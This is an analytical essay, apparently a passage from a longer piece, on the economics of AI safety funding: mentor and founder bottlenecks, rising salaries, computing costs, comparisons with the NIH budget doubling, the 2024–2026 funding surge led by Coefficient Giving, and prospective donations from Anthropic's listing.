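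The numbers are higher in a survey of 123 alumni. In the cohorts shown by MATS (2026), 83% to 100% of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation, although its written summary gives a lower range. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound. These figures don't measure how many fellows would have found safety jobs anyway.

The survey also asked how MATS had helped. Better research or technical skills got the most mentions (32), but 30 people mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Better skills make someone more useful, whereas a stronger CV may only decide which applicant gets a job that an organisation would have filled anyway, unless it lets the employer take a risk on someone new.

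People who know MATS disagree about whether its growth has lowered the standard of participants. In the discussion of Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), a critic said that the typical participant had become worse over the last few cohorts, and that half of the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disagreed, saying that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 but 4.3% in summer 2025, and that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all risen.

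The critic replied that mentors increasingly wanted machine learning skill, so their ratings could rise even as participants understood the larger problem less well. Kidd agreed that most mentors now cared more about carrying out research than about strategy, and saw this as a good thing. Because the two were judging different abilities, a funder who mainly wants experiments can conclude that MATS grew without losing quality, while one who wants people to set the field's direction has more reason to worry.

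### An illustration: doubling a training budget

In an example with invented numbers, a field has 100 mentors, and each can train two people a year. One trainee in five becomes a mentor three years later, and no mentors leave. The budget pays for 200 trainees a year until a donor doubles it, making it enough for 400.

The extra money doesn't increase the number of people trained in the first three years, because the 100 existing mentors can't take on anyone else. The first 40 new mentors arrive in year 4, and the field can't use the whole budget until year 6. The table compares this timeline with two ways to speed it up, leaving out the cost of the research managers and the senior recruits.

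| Trainees per year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total for years 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Doubled budget, no other change | 200 | 200 | 200 | 280 | 360 | 400 | 1,240 |
| Research managers free each mentor to take a third trainee | 300 | 300 | 300 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,700 |
| 50 senior people from other fields start mentoring in year 2 | 200 | 300 | 300 | 380 | 400 | 400 | 1,580 |

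With no other change, doubling the funding increases the number of people trained by 24% over five years and 62% over ten. The power-law exponent η is zero for the first three years, about 0.3 over five years and about 0.7 over ten. (The five-year figure coincidentally matches Cook's guess for research spending.) Returns in the same field can therefore diminish very steeply for a funder who needs results in three years and fairly mildly for one who can wait ten.

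Paying research managers to free up mentors' time works fastest. If they take over enough planning and administration for each mentor to accept a third trainee, the number of trainees immediately rises by half. But each trainee may get less of the mentor's attention and learn less. The original 200 trainees a year produce 40 future mentors. With 300 trainees, about 13% would have to become mentors to produce the same 40. If the share fell from 20% to 10%, the field would train more people now but later gain only 30 mentors a year.

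Senior recruits take longer to help because the example gives them a year to learn the field, but they still start two years before the first home-grown mentors. Several programmes now try to recruit such people. Kidd planned a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a six-week to six-month Anthropic residency for established technical leaders, a paid fellowship called M3 for senior security professionals, and a course in Washington for technical people moving into policy. Most of these programmes are too new to show how many participants will stay and supervise others.

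In practice, mentors also leave, and many of the best trainees go to AI companies, where they may never mentor anyone outside the company. If a smaller share of trainees became mentors, a larger budget would take even longer to have an effect.

### Founders

A field with plenty of researchers and mentors still needs people to start the organisations that employ them. Kidd estimated in 2025 that the number of people applying to mentor at MATS was growing by 50% a year, and the number of researchers working on AI safety by 25%. At that rate, the field would double in about three years and grow tenfold in about ten. Kidd wanted the field to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in eight years, which would require 33% to 78% growth a year. He thought the main limits on growth were shortages of founders and training programmes.

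In Kidd's view, AI safety discourages founders. Researchers get more status and often better pay, and people who worry about AI catastrophes tend to be more cautious than the typical founder. He also said that some grantmakers had deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations. He presented these as opinions with less evidence than he would like, and acknowledged a conflict of interest as the founder of such an organisation.

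The best evidence for a founder shortage comes from funders. According to Coefficient Giving, most activities that would improve the outlook for transformative AI have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications. Its examples include policy advice in important but neglected countries, tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use, and technology for verifying international AI treaties. In the five-project example, funders would know what F and G should be, but nobody would have offered to run them.

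Coefficient uses active grantmaking to fill some of these gaps. It recruits founders and reshapes each project around the founder's strengths and strategic views. This takes much more staff time than assessing an application, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes that time as scarce too.

The April 2026 review, however, found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders. Its guess is that the number of organisations started each year is in the low tens. Potential founders may exist but lack support, in which case incubators would help more than recruitment. Incubators usually require a reputation in research, so they may also be excluding the managers that new organisations need.

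The critic who thought MATS participants had become worse also doubted that encouraging more founders would do much good. Unlike a business, which loses its customers if its product is useless, a safety nonprofit can keep going for years without doing any good, so its leader needs to understand the problem independently. The critic expected that many young people urged to start something in AI safety would end up selling training environments to AI companies. Kidd knew of only two such startups to come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations he thought were helping. The critic predicted many more of these startups within one or two years. If people with good judgement are rare among potential founders, the marginal return on recruiting founders will fall quickly after the first few.

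Funders and training programmes did more to address these shortages in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites people to launch ambitious AI safety projects, and Coefficient Giving thinks many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by starting their own projects. MATS (2026) moved to three fellowships a year and added a track for founders and people who want to build the field. It says its alumni have founded more than 30 initiatives.

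Coefficient also approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. This could bring in experienced people much faster than a fellowship for beginners, but the institute still has to attract the mathematicians, and they will need time to find problems where their skills help.

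### Which shortages money can fix within a year

Money works fastest when suitable people are already available. It can pay for training places for applicants whom mentors have already ranked, junior researchers at organisations with supervisors to spare, and finance and legal staff from outside the field. It can also pay for research managers to free up mentors' time. These managers are currently hard to find, but employers can search more widely for them because they don't need to be outstanding researchers. Experienced scientists and security specialists can probably start contributing within a year if somebody persuades them to move, although they may not be ready to lead others.

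Training a beginner to choose good problems and supervise others takes several years. So does learning how a government works from the inside. Senior operations staff also need time to learn the field, because personal contacts and unwritten knowledge matter a lot in it. Higher salaries may move the few people who already have these skills between safety organisations without increasing their number.

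A founder can get a grant within weeks, but a new organisation usually needs years before it can use a large budget well. Timaeus, for example, had eight staff in the 2025 headcount, about two years after its first grants from Manifund regrantors.

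## Rising salaries and computing costs, with evidence from other research fields

A research budget roughly equals the number of researchers multiplied by what each one costs. If a field's budget doubles and all the new money goes into higher pay, the field gains no researchers. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, Romer (2001) argued that American innovation policy had overlooked this for two decades, with the government subsidising companies' demand for scientists and engineers without asking whether universities would train more of them.

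### How sixfold spending can buy only three times the staff

Suppose a field spends $20 million a year on 100 researchers, who cost $200,000 each. A few years later it spends $120 million, but a researcher now costs $400,000. Spending has risen sixfold, while research staff has only tripled, to 300. The field is spending an extra $100 million a year for 200 more researchers, or $500,000 for each one, because $20 million of the increase went to raises for the original 100.

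If every researcher does the same amount of good, these numbers imply an exponent η of about 0.61, roughly the top of the range Cook used for safety research. This estimate includes only the effect of pay and doesn't account for running out of good projects.

This calculation assumes that the field's own spending pushed up pay. AI companies might have done it instead, by competing for the same people. In that case the original $20 million would now pay for only 50 researchers, and six times the money would pay for six times as many. Each dollar would buy less than it used to, but returns in staff wouldn't diminish as spending grew. The totals alone can't distinguish these two cases, but the difference matters to a funder deciding whether to give more. The next $400,000 buys a whole extra researcher if AI companies set salaries, and less than one if the funder's own money is driving them up.

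### Pay in job notices

In 2024, METR advertised for research scientists at $158,000 to $365,000. It offered researchers $250,000 to $450,000 in *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, listed on a job board in March 2026, and higher pay in *Member of Technical Staff*, listed on another board in June. The table compares these salaries with June 2026 pay in the Center for AI Safety's *Research Scientist* notice and with pay in two versions of Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*.

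| Employer | Date | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 2024 | $158,000–$365,000 |
| METR | March 2026 | $250,000–$450,000 |
| METR | June 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | June 2026 | $170,000–$220,000 |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | $280,000–$625,000 |
| Anthropic | Early 2026 | $350,000–$500,000 |

METR's minimum salary rose by 81% in about two years and its maximum by 38%. The jobs aren't quite the same, since METR merged several research roles into one, but pay clearly went up. Anthropic's figures are harder to interpret, because the minimum rose by a quarter while the maximum fell by a fifth. They also exclude equity, which Anthropic offers on top of salary and a nonprofit can't.

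METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and the top of its range is now about level with Anthropic's. This suggests that METR's salaries depend largely on what AI companies pay, so the increase is at least partly a downward shift of the curve. Other nonprofits haven't followed. The Center for AI Safety's maximum is below METR's minimum, and the middle of METR's range is about twice the middle of the Center's. If funders encouraged every safety nonprofit to match METR's salaries, they could cause something like the doubling in the example without changing who works where.

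### When higher pay is worth the money

Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to consider how they could achieve more with bigger budgets, including by offering "higher salaries to compete for top talent". It adds that not every organisation should grow.

The best argument for paying more is that researchers differ enormously in productivity. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) used a survey that asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. Their answers indicate how productive each professor expects to be. By this measure, a researcher at the 90th percentile of a broad field is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Within narrower fields, and after accounting for other differences, the ratio is about 29.

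These estimates reflect what researchers believe about themselves, based on hypothetical choices, and Bertolotti and colleagues treat them as plausible upper bounds. Even if the true gap is far smaller, an employer should still pay twice the salary for someone three times as productive. But the employer has to recognise that person, which safety organisations find difficult.

When an employer raises salaries, the field gains less than the employer does, because some raises only move researchers between nonprofits. A raise adds a safety researcher if it persuades an engineer to leave a job in advertising or keeps someone from leaving the field. Coefficient funds many of the organisations competing for the same people, so it may be bidding against itself.

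A recent Coefficient grant suggests that costs need not rise steeply. Coefficient renewed its support for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. That is more than double what it gave over the previous four years, so its annual support has risen at least 2.7-fold. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. If Coefficient's share of Epoch's income stays about the same and its annual support hasn't risen much more than 2.7-fold, the cost of each unit of capacity has hardly changed. But part of the tripling is still only planned, and Epoch may have to pay more for later hires.

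### When computing raises output

Computing is attractive to a funder that is short of staff, because an organisation can spend ten times as much on it without finding or supervising anyone new, and one grant can cover the whole increase. Safety researchers also buy so little of the world's computing that they are unlikely to raise its price. Computing-heavy AI research was one of the "money pits" that Karnofsky put off in 2021, but by 2026 Coefficient Giving was encouraging its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets.

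The value of extra computing depends on whether researchers have time to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher costs $400,000 a year and has time to design and interpret 40 experiments, each of which needs $2,000 of computing. With a computing budget of $40,000, the researcher can run 20 experiments, at an average cost of $22,000 including salary. Another $40,000 raises total spending by only 9% but doubles the number of experiments, which lowers the average cost to $12,000. A further $40,000 would pay for 20 more experiments, but the researcher would not have time to design or interpret them.

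In practice, the limits are less abrupt, because the researcher could spend the last $40,000 on testing a larger model or repeating a test more times. This is useful if a safety method that works on small models might fail on large ones, or if an AI agent succeeds so rarely that a few attempts would miss it. It is of little use if everyone already expects the larger experiment to give the same answer. Researchers can spend almost any amount on computing, so a field's budget can keep growing long after the useful experiments have run out, which makes total spending a poor measure of how much research is going on.

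Very small grants can make a difference to beginners. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, from BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, describes 77 grants averaging about $650 each, mostly for computing and access to commercial AI models. Recipients used them to test models, train small ones and repeat published safety research. A funder would need to make about 15,000 grants of that size to spend $10 million. BlueDot Impact thought that some of its most valuable grants had nothing to do with computing. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited requests ranging from quick grants for model access to start-up funding for whole organisations.

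Romer considered a similar defence of research subsidies, that companies can spend the extra money on computers and laboratory equipment even if the number of scientists is fixed. He replied that subsidising equipment alone would be a much cheaper way to get more of it, because most research spending goes on salaries. A safety funder can apply this by paying for computing separately when a team lacks it, instead of raising the team's whole budget.

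### Public research spending and scientists' pay

The best-known measurement of how research money affects pay comes from the economist Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Goolsbee compared changes in federal research spending with the wages of scientists and engineers from 1968 to 1994, a period with large swings in defence spending. The wage data came from the Current Population Survey, a large survey of American households.

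Pay rose when the government spent more on research, particularly in occupations close to defence. Between 1980 and 1984, federal research spending grew by 11% as a share of GDP. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimates that this raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. If spending on physicists also grew by 11%, more than half of the increase went to higher wages, and the amount of physics done rose by only about 4.5%.

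According to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, had no such gains. A general boom in engineering pay is therefore less likely to explain the result, but the defence build-up may also have raised demand for physicists in other ways.

Goolsbee concluded that ordinary estimates of what research subsidies achieve could be 30% to 50% too high, which would make the true effect about two-thirds to three-quarters of the estimate. In the sixfold example, spending grows by 500% and staff by 200%, so growth in spending overstates growth in staff by 150%. This is considerably more pessimistic than Goolsbee's evidence. He also found that companies without federal money had to pay their scientists more, so they could afford less research. That cost would not appear in a funder's own accounts.

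### The doubling of the NIH budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had an experience closer to AI safety's recent one. Congress raised its budget from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, then almost stopped increasing it. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) estimated the real increase at 76% using consumer prices and 66% using an index of biomedical research costs. Research costs therefore rose only about 6% more than consumer prices, and rising prices alone took a fairly small part of the money.

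Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley (2015), in *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, compared 2003 with the average for 1995–1998, after inflation:

| | 1995–1998 average | 2003 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $12bn | $22bn | 83% |
| Number of awards | 7,080 | 10,393 | 47% |
| Average grant | $255,000 | $313,000 | 23% |
| Applications | 24,355 | 34,710 | 43% |

The number of researchers grew more slowly than the NIH's budget. According to Freeman and Van Reenen, senior life science faculty increased by 13% while the budget doubled, and biology postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate) increased by 18%. Many of the additional postdocs came from abroad. The NIH doesn't pay for all of these people, and larger grants can buy equipment and technicians, so the gap doesn't measure waste.

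Research output also showed no clear jump. Freeman and Van Reenen found that biomedical publications from American laboratories grew at a steady rate after 1999, and that biology and medicine didn't gain a larger share of the country's scientific articles. They acknowledged that nobody knows what would have happened without the extra money, and that article counts don't measure quality.

Hur and colleagues studied individual postdocs using 3,669 responses to national surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2003. After the budget rose, people stayed in postdoc jobs for longer, but the number of articles each had published over the previous five years didn't change significantly. For the 2001 survey, those five years include some from before the doubling, which would make any effect look smaller. A flat average per person is also compatible with either good or bad returns, because total output doubles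 if twice as many postdocs each publish as much as before.

Freeman and Van Reenen mainly blamed the speed. They assumed that disruption rises more than proportionately with the size of a change, since building five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as building one. If disruption rises with the square of the number of people hired, hiring 100 in one year causes five times as much disruption as hiring 20 a year for five years. The NIH also had less choice than a foundation about when to spend, because it couldn't carry unspent money into the next year. *Doubling Down* (Sampat, 2023) describes pressure to award grants quickly.

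After the growth stopped, the budget lost value, and by 2007 it could buy 10.9% less research than in 2004. Between 2003 and 2006, new submissions for the grants that support individual scientists' laboratories rose by 18%, new awards fell by 20%, and the success rate dropped from 24% to 16%. Researchers responded by applying more often, which left them less time for research and for reviewing each other's proposals. The boom had drawn many of the people now competing for grants into the field, as the Future Fund's money did in AI safety on a smaller scale. Sampat judged the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best", and recommended gradual increases combined with experiments on how to choose grants.

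### What extra money does for a single laboratory

Research funding can still raise output. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (Sattari, Bae and colleagues, 2022) linked payroll records from 72 American university campuses to biomedical publications. It compared each laboratory with itself in years when it had more or less NIH funding, which removes lasting differences between strong and weak laboratories. An extra $100,000 led to about 0.8 more publications over the following three years, more than half of them in the third year. Funding hardly predicted publications from before the money arrived, so the NIH probably wasn't just rewarding laboratories that had already improved, though it could have picked some that were about to improve.

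Most of the additional papers didn't have the head of the laboratory as an author. This may explain why Jacob and Lefgren, who counted each scientist's own papers, found so little effect in a stricter comparison. They compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one, which is close to the ideal test for a funding bar. According to *The Impact of Research Funding on Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (2020), they found that a grant led to only about one more publication in five years. Some of the scientists who missed out may also have found money elsewhere.

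The results of Sattari and colleagues imply an exponent of only about 0.1. Their average laboratory had $362,198 a year, and people who had worked there published 27 papers a year, so 28% more money produced about 3% more papers. However, many of those papers had little to do with the laboratory's grant, which makes the response look weaker than it was. By contrast, *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (2016) cites a calculation that a 10% larger laboratory budget yields 7.5% more articles, an exponent of about 0.76. Measurements from established fields therefore span an even wider range than Cook's guesses.

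Studies of single laboratories also miss the effect that Goolsbee measured. One laboratory that wins a grant can hire at the going rate, but when every laboratory gets more money, they bid against each other for staff. Returns for a whole field should therefore diminish faster than these studies suggest. Evidence on larger areas of research is still fairly encouraging. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used quirks in the NIH's rules that gave some research areas extra money for reasons unrelated to their promise. They found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding led to a net gain of 2.3 private-sector patents.

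### How far the comparison holds for AI safety

AI safety resembles these fields to the extent that it depends on people who take years to train. If several organisations want the same experienced research leader, more money raises that person's salary, as it raised physicists' salaries in the 1980s. The shortage of mentors also makes sudden growth disruptive. A field that expands quickly on one donor's money will have too many applicants if the donor stops giving.

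For most other staff, AI safety is in a better position. Only about 1,100 people worked in it full-time in 2025, while the workforce in machine learning and software is far larger. Hiring a few hundred people from that workforce would barely affect pay in those occupations. The NIH could similarly draw on foreign researchers, who may have helped to keep its costs down. People from outside can also expand a field much faster than those who enter by the usual route. Romer reports that as American universities expanded their science and engineering programmes between 1986 and 1995, the number of doctorates awarded to US citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number awarded to foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000.

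Safety organisations have to pay prices set by the much larger AI industry. When an AI company raises salaries, safety research becomes more expensive even if safety funders give nothing extra that year. METR's recent salary increases are probably due more to this than to philanthropic spending, so they are weak evidence that safety funding is running into diminishing returns.

Computing also matters much more in AI safety than it did in the older fields. In the 1990s American universities spent only 5% to 7% of their research budgets on equipment, so most of any increase had to go to people. A safety organisation can spend far more of its money on computing, and some of that computing now runs AI systems that do research work. Anthropic lists automated alignment research among its alignment team's topics. If AI agents write the code and analyse the results, the researcher in the earlier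 example might handle 200 experiments a year instead of 40, and the extra computing budget would no longer be wasted. Someone still has to choose the questions and notice when an agent has made a mistake. As each experienced researcher can direct more of this work, employers will have reason to offer them even higher salaries.

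## The rapid growth in funding from 2024 to 2026

Coefficient Giving expects its commitments to AI safety to grow about sixfold in two years, whereas the NIH budget took five years to double. This makes it the largest test so far of how fast returns diminish in the field. The test is imperfect because Coefficient helped choose its own budget, while Congress set the NIH's. Coefficient also raised its budget partly because it thought it was finding more good projects. Some of the extra spending is therefore probably a response to better opportunities, and only the rest tests how returns fall as more money goes to the same set of opportunities.

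### How much the funding grew

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million.

Other counts include different grants. Coefficient's published grants under its AI fund and its general fund for catastrophic risks total about $400 million for 2025. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization's technical safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. The team's giving therefore more than tripled, while by another measure giving in 2025 roughly doubled.

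The table uses the $400 million figure and adds rough estimates from mid-2026 for other large funders. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit, Schmidt Sciences is the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and Lightcone Commons is a shared funding round that started in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
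| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20m |

Longview's 2026 figure assumes that the second half of the year matches the first. The OpenAI Foundation's figure covers its whole programme on "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models. The totals may count some money twice, because funders give to each other. If the estimates are roughly right, these seven funders will together give 3.3 times as much in 2026 as in 2025, and Coefficient's share will fall from about 75% to 56%.

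### Larger grants and faster decisions

As late as March 2026, Coefficient wasn't sure that its AI giving would rise much that year. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, explained in a letter that grantmakers had to split their time between giving more to existing groups and helping to start new ones that could use a lot of money later. New groups take far more staff time per dollar at first, and Berger preferred long-term growth to a higher total for 2026.

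Very large grants then helped raise the total anyway. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. This is Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, equal to about 3,700 average grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three. The three grants total about $298 million, equal to 85% of everything Coefficient committed in these areas in 2025. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

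Grants of this size make a funder more dependent on a few organisations being able to grow well.

Coefficient also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and investigations are shorter. One commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* thought that funders across the field were checking grants less rigorously than a year earlier. Shorter checks let more weak projects through. They do little harm when a grant is clearly above the funding bar, and Coefficient says it removed steps especially for those grants.

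Coefficient's staff have also moved towards active grantmaking. Coefficient closed one open call for proposals so that staff had time to recruit founders, although it would have liked to do both. It wanted them to start projects such as a credible scorecard of AI companies, better monitoring of models' written reasoning, and more specialised outside auditors. A researcher with a decent unsolicited proposal might reasonably have concluded that money had become scarcer, even though total funding was rising.

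### Are there too few grantmakers?

In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient's AI teams, argued for hiring more grantmakers on the grounds that each would probably move at least $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He said dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, through both grants and investments.

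The lower figure is close to the average amount a grantmaker handles. A commenter guessed that about 50 people in the world worked full-time on AI safety grants. Dividing the $1.77 billion in the table among them gives $35 million each. But losing one grantmaker wouldn't necessarily leave all of that money unspent, since colleagues could pick up some of the best grants. Muehlhauser's argument depends on his further claim that the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

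The recent history of Coefficient's technical safety team supports his view. The team's headcount tripled as its giving more than tripled, and staff thought the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. Even so, only three people were investigating its grants in late 2025. This suggests that at the 2024 level of spending, the team had been short of time to find good projects, although the team was judging the quality of its own grants.

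Scott Alexander, who runs ACX Grants, was the Survival and Flourishing Fund evaluator who objected that Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell could each use another $10 million well. The fund's temporary evaluators give millions of dollars to groups like these after a month or two of work. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if it is too hard for temporary evaluators, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

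Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year. Muehlhauser gave four reasons for such gaps, and hiring another grantmaker would help with two of them, unexamined room for growth and the queue for renewals. It would do little for a group that wants other donors, or for spending that Coefficient has already judged too weak, so part of the gap Alexander noticed has little to do with a shortage of staff.

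The five funding gaps Alexander lists also total only $50 million, about 5% of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. They show that some fairly easy grants remained, but not that there were enough to use the whole budget.

Muehlhauser added that much of the new staff time would probably go into strategy and the slow work of recruiting founders. This makes a staff shortage more plausible. It also makes $30 million in the first year look optimistic for a hire who mostly does this work, unless the new founders receive very large grants.

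The commenter who counted 50 grantmakers compared them with about 1,400 people working on AI safety, or 28 per grantmaker. The commenter couldn't see why 50 weren't enough, since many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants, and renewals should be quick. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant group was people who could work on AI safety if funded. The commenter was unconvinced, since that group might include nearly everyone. The dispute is about how many good projects an extra grantmaker would find, which neither number measures.

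Coefficient's hiring drew more criticism. It extended the deadline for grantmaker applications because it had received too few, then told rejected candidates that it had received over 1,500. Critics asked why it didn't hire the runners-up. Muehlhauser said that it often ended hiring rounds with too few people above its bar, and that it kept the bar high partly because managers' time is scarce. If a slightly weaker grantmaker would still send $30 million to useful projects a year earlier, rejecting that person is a large loss. Coefficient's policy makes sense only if such people would choose much worse projects or take up a lot of time that managers could use better. Research organisations give a similar reason for rejecting promising juniors while senior posts stay empty.

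Another commenter said there was plenty of money but few strong applicants. In that case, the value of more grantmakers depends mostly on whether active grantmaking works, and the commenter suspected that active grantmaking was very hard. Berger's letter offers some evidence that it can work. He says many of Coefficient's best grants were far above its bar but existed only because staff had first recruited a founder or more or less incubated the organisation. A count of the failed attempts would help show how often such efforts succeed and how much staff time each success takes.

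### What a sixfold rise should have done to returns

If AI safety's returns curve hadn't moved since 2024, a sixfold rise in spending would reduce the marginal return to 6^(−0.7), or about 29%, of its 2024 value under Cook and Corlouer's central exponent of 0.3. Under logarithmic returns, it would fall to one-sixth of its 2024 value, or 17%.

New projects would make the marginal return fall less. The simplest assumption is that the number of projects grows by the same proportion at every level of quality. If it triples, a sixfold budget lowers the marginal return only as much as a doubled budget would have with the original projects. The table shows the marginal return in 2026 as a percentage of its 2024 value.

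| Number of projects compared with 2024 | η = 0.6 | η = 0.3 | η = 0.1 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 49% | 29% | 20% | 17% |
| 1.5 times as many | 57% | 38% | 29% | 25% |
| 3 times as many | 76% | 62% | 54% | 50% |
| 6 times as many | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Whatever the exponent, the marginal return stays the same only if the list of projects grows as fast as the budget. The field's workforce has grown much more slowly than the budget, by an estimated 21% to 25% a year, or about 50% over two years. If the list grew at the same rate as the workforce, the marginal return would be 38% of its former value at the central exponent. The list can grow faster than the workforce if the average quality of proposals improves or each researcher can use more computing power.

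Coefficient has not described anything like a fall to 38%. In March, Berger wrote that funding was still well short of the opportunities across all its focus areas. After August, Coefficient said it was finding many opportunities it was excited about and still expected to refuse good proposals. The technical team's 3.4-fold increase in 2025 allows a more specific comparison. Under a power law, average and marginal returns fall by the same proportion. With an exponent of 0.3 and an unchanged list of opportunities, the average good done per dollar would therefore drop to 42% of its 2024 level, but staff thought it had hardly changed.

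The curve might have shifted in technical research because AI became more capable. According to Berger, this had made useful safety experiments easier to do by early 2025. Before then the team had been short of promising research approaches, and afterwards it was mainly short of money and people. AI progress would have caused this shift even if Coefficient's budget had stayed flat.

Grantmakers could still overlook a large fall. GiveWell's and Coefficient's assessments of the same global health grants differed by a factor of roughly 3, and a drop to 29% is a fall by a similar factor, 3.5. AI safety grants are at least as hard to judge. A team that has just tripled its giving also has a motive to believe that the new grants are as good as the old ones.

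Coefficient's giving in other areas suggests that its bar fell too. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million during 2026, almost as fast as its AI safety grants. In November 2026 it promised another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2027 and 2028. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that Coefficient and Good Ventures are speeding up their spending because they expect much more philanthropic money in the coming years. Good projects are unlikely to have multiplied in AI safety, biosecurity and malaria at the same time, although cuts to foreign aid did open gaps in global health. A funder that expects to have more money, and to be joined by more rich donors, has less reason to save in any of these areas.

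Shorter timelines also weaken the case for saving, which gives funders a reason to lower their bar. At an exponent of 0.3, lowering the bar to 29% of its old level would raise spending sixfold even if no new projects appeared. Coefficient halved its global health bar in 2026, but doesn't seem to have published a comparable figure for AI safety.

The sixfold figure probably also overstates how much more work the field is doing. Some of the money went to higher salaries, and Coefficient counts commitments, which can cover several years. As a hypothetical example, if the average grant lasted one year in 2024 and two in 2026, annual spending would have risen only threefold, and the marginal return on an unchanged list would be 46% of its old value. The large grants to Redwood and Epoch last two and three years, so adjusting for grant length may matter a lot.

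The most plausible reading is that the list of good projects grew considerably, especially in technical research, but more slowly than the money, and that Coefficient lowered its bar to spend the rest. This fits Muehlhauser's remark that some spending at good organisations falls below the bar, which means that the best groups already have uses for money that Coefficient considers too weak. It is too early to judge this by the results, because grantees have had little time to spend the money from 2026, and a commitment of $160 million to a new organisation shows only what Coefficient expects from it.

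### The donations still to come

The next increase could be much larger. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of donations, valued below at the 23 November closing price of $87.64.

| Source | Approximate value | When money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74bn | No timetable yet |
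| Staff pledges and the company's match | $70bn | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | $118bn | Up to a year after the listing for most shares |

The founders' pledges are the least certain. Each of the seven founders has promised to give away 80% of their stake, but the pledges aren't legally binding, and Anthropic describes them in its filing for the listing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients. They could satisfy the pledge by moving shares into private foundations or donor-advised funds, which are accounts that let a donor take the tax benefit now and choose charities later. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is cast. Fear of losing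 control of the company therefore shouldn't stop them from giving.

About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged shares. The company matches these pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. This money is closer to reaching charities, but it could stay in donor-advised funds for years because they have no annual payout requirement.

Anthropic has already put 846.8 million shares into the Public Benefit Fund, but it wholly owns the fund, and the fund may do very little for AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because that work also has commercial value. It gives help with AI's effects on workers as an example of what the fund might pay for, and mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic says roughly a fifth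 of its shares will go to the public good, but Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) shows that only a quarter of that is the new fund. The rest comes from existing pledges and matches.

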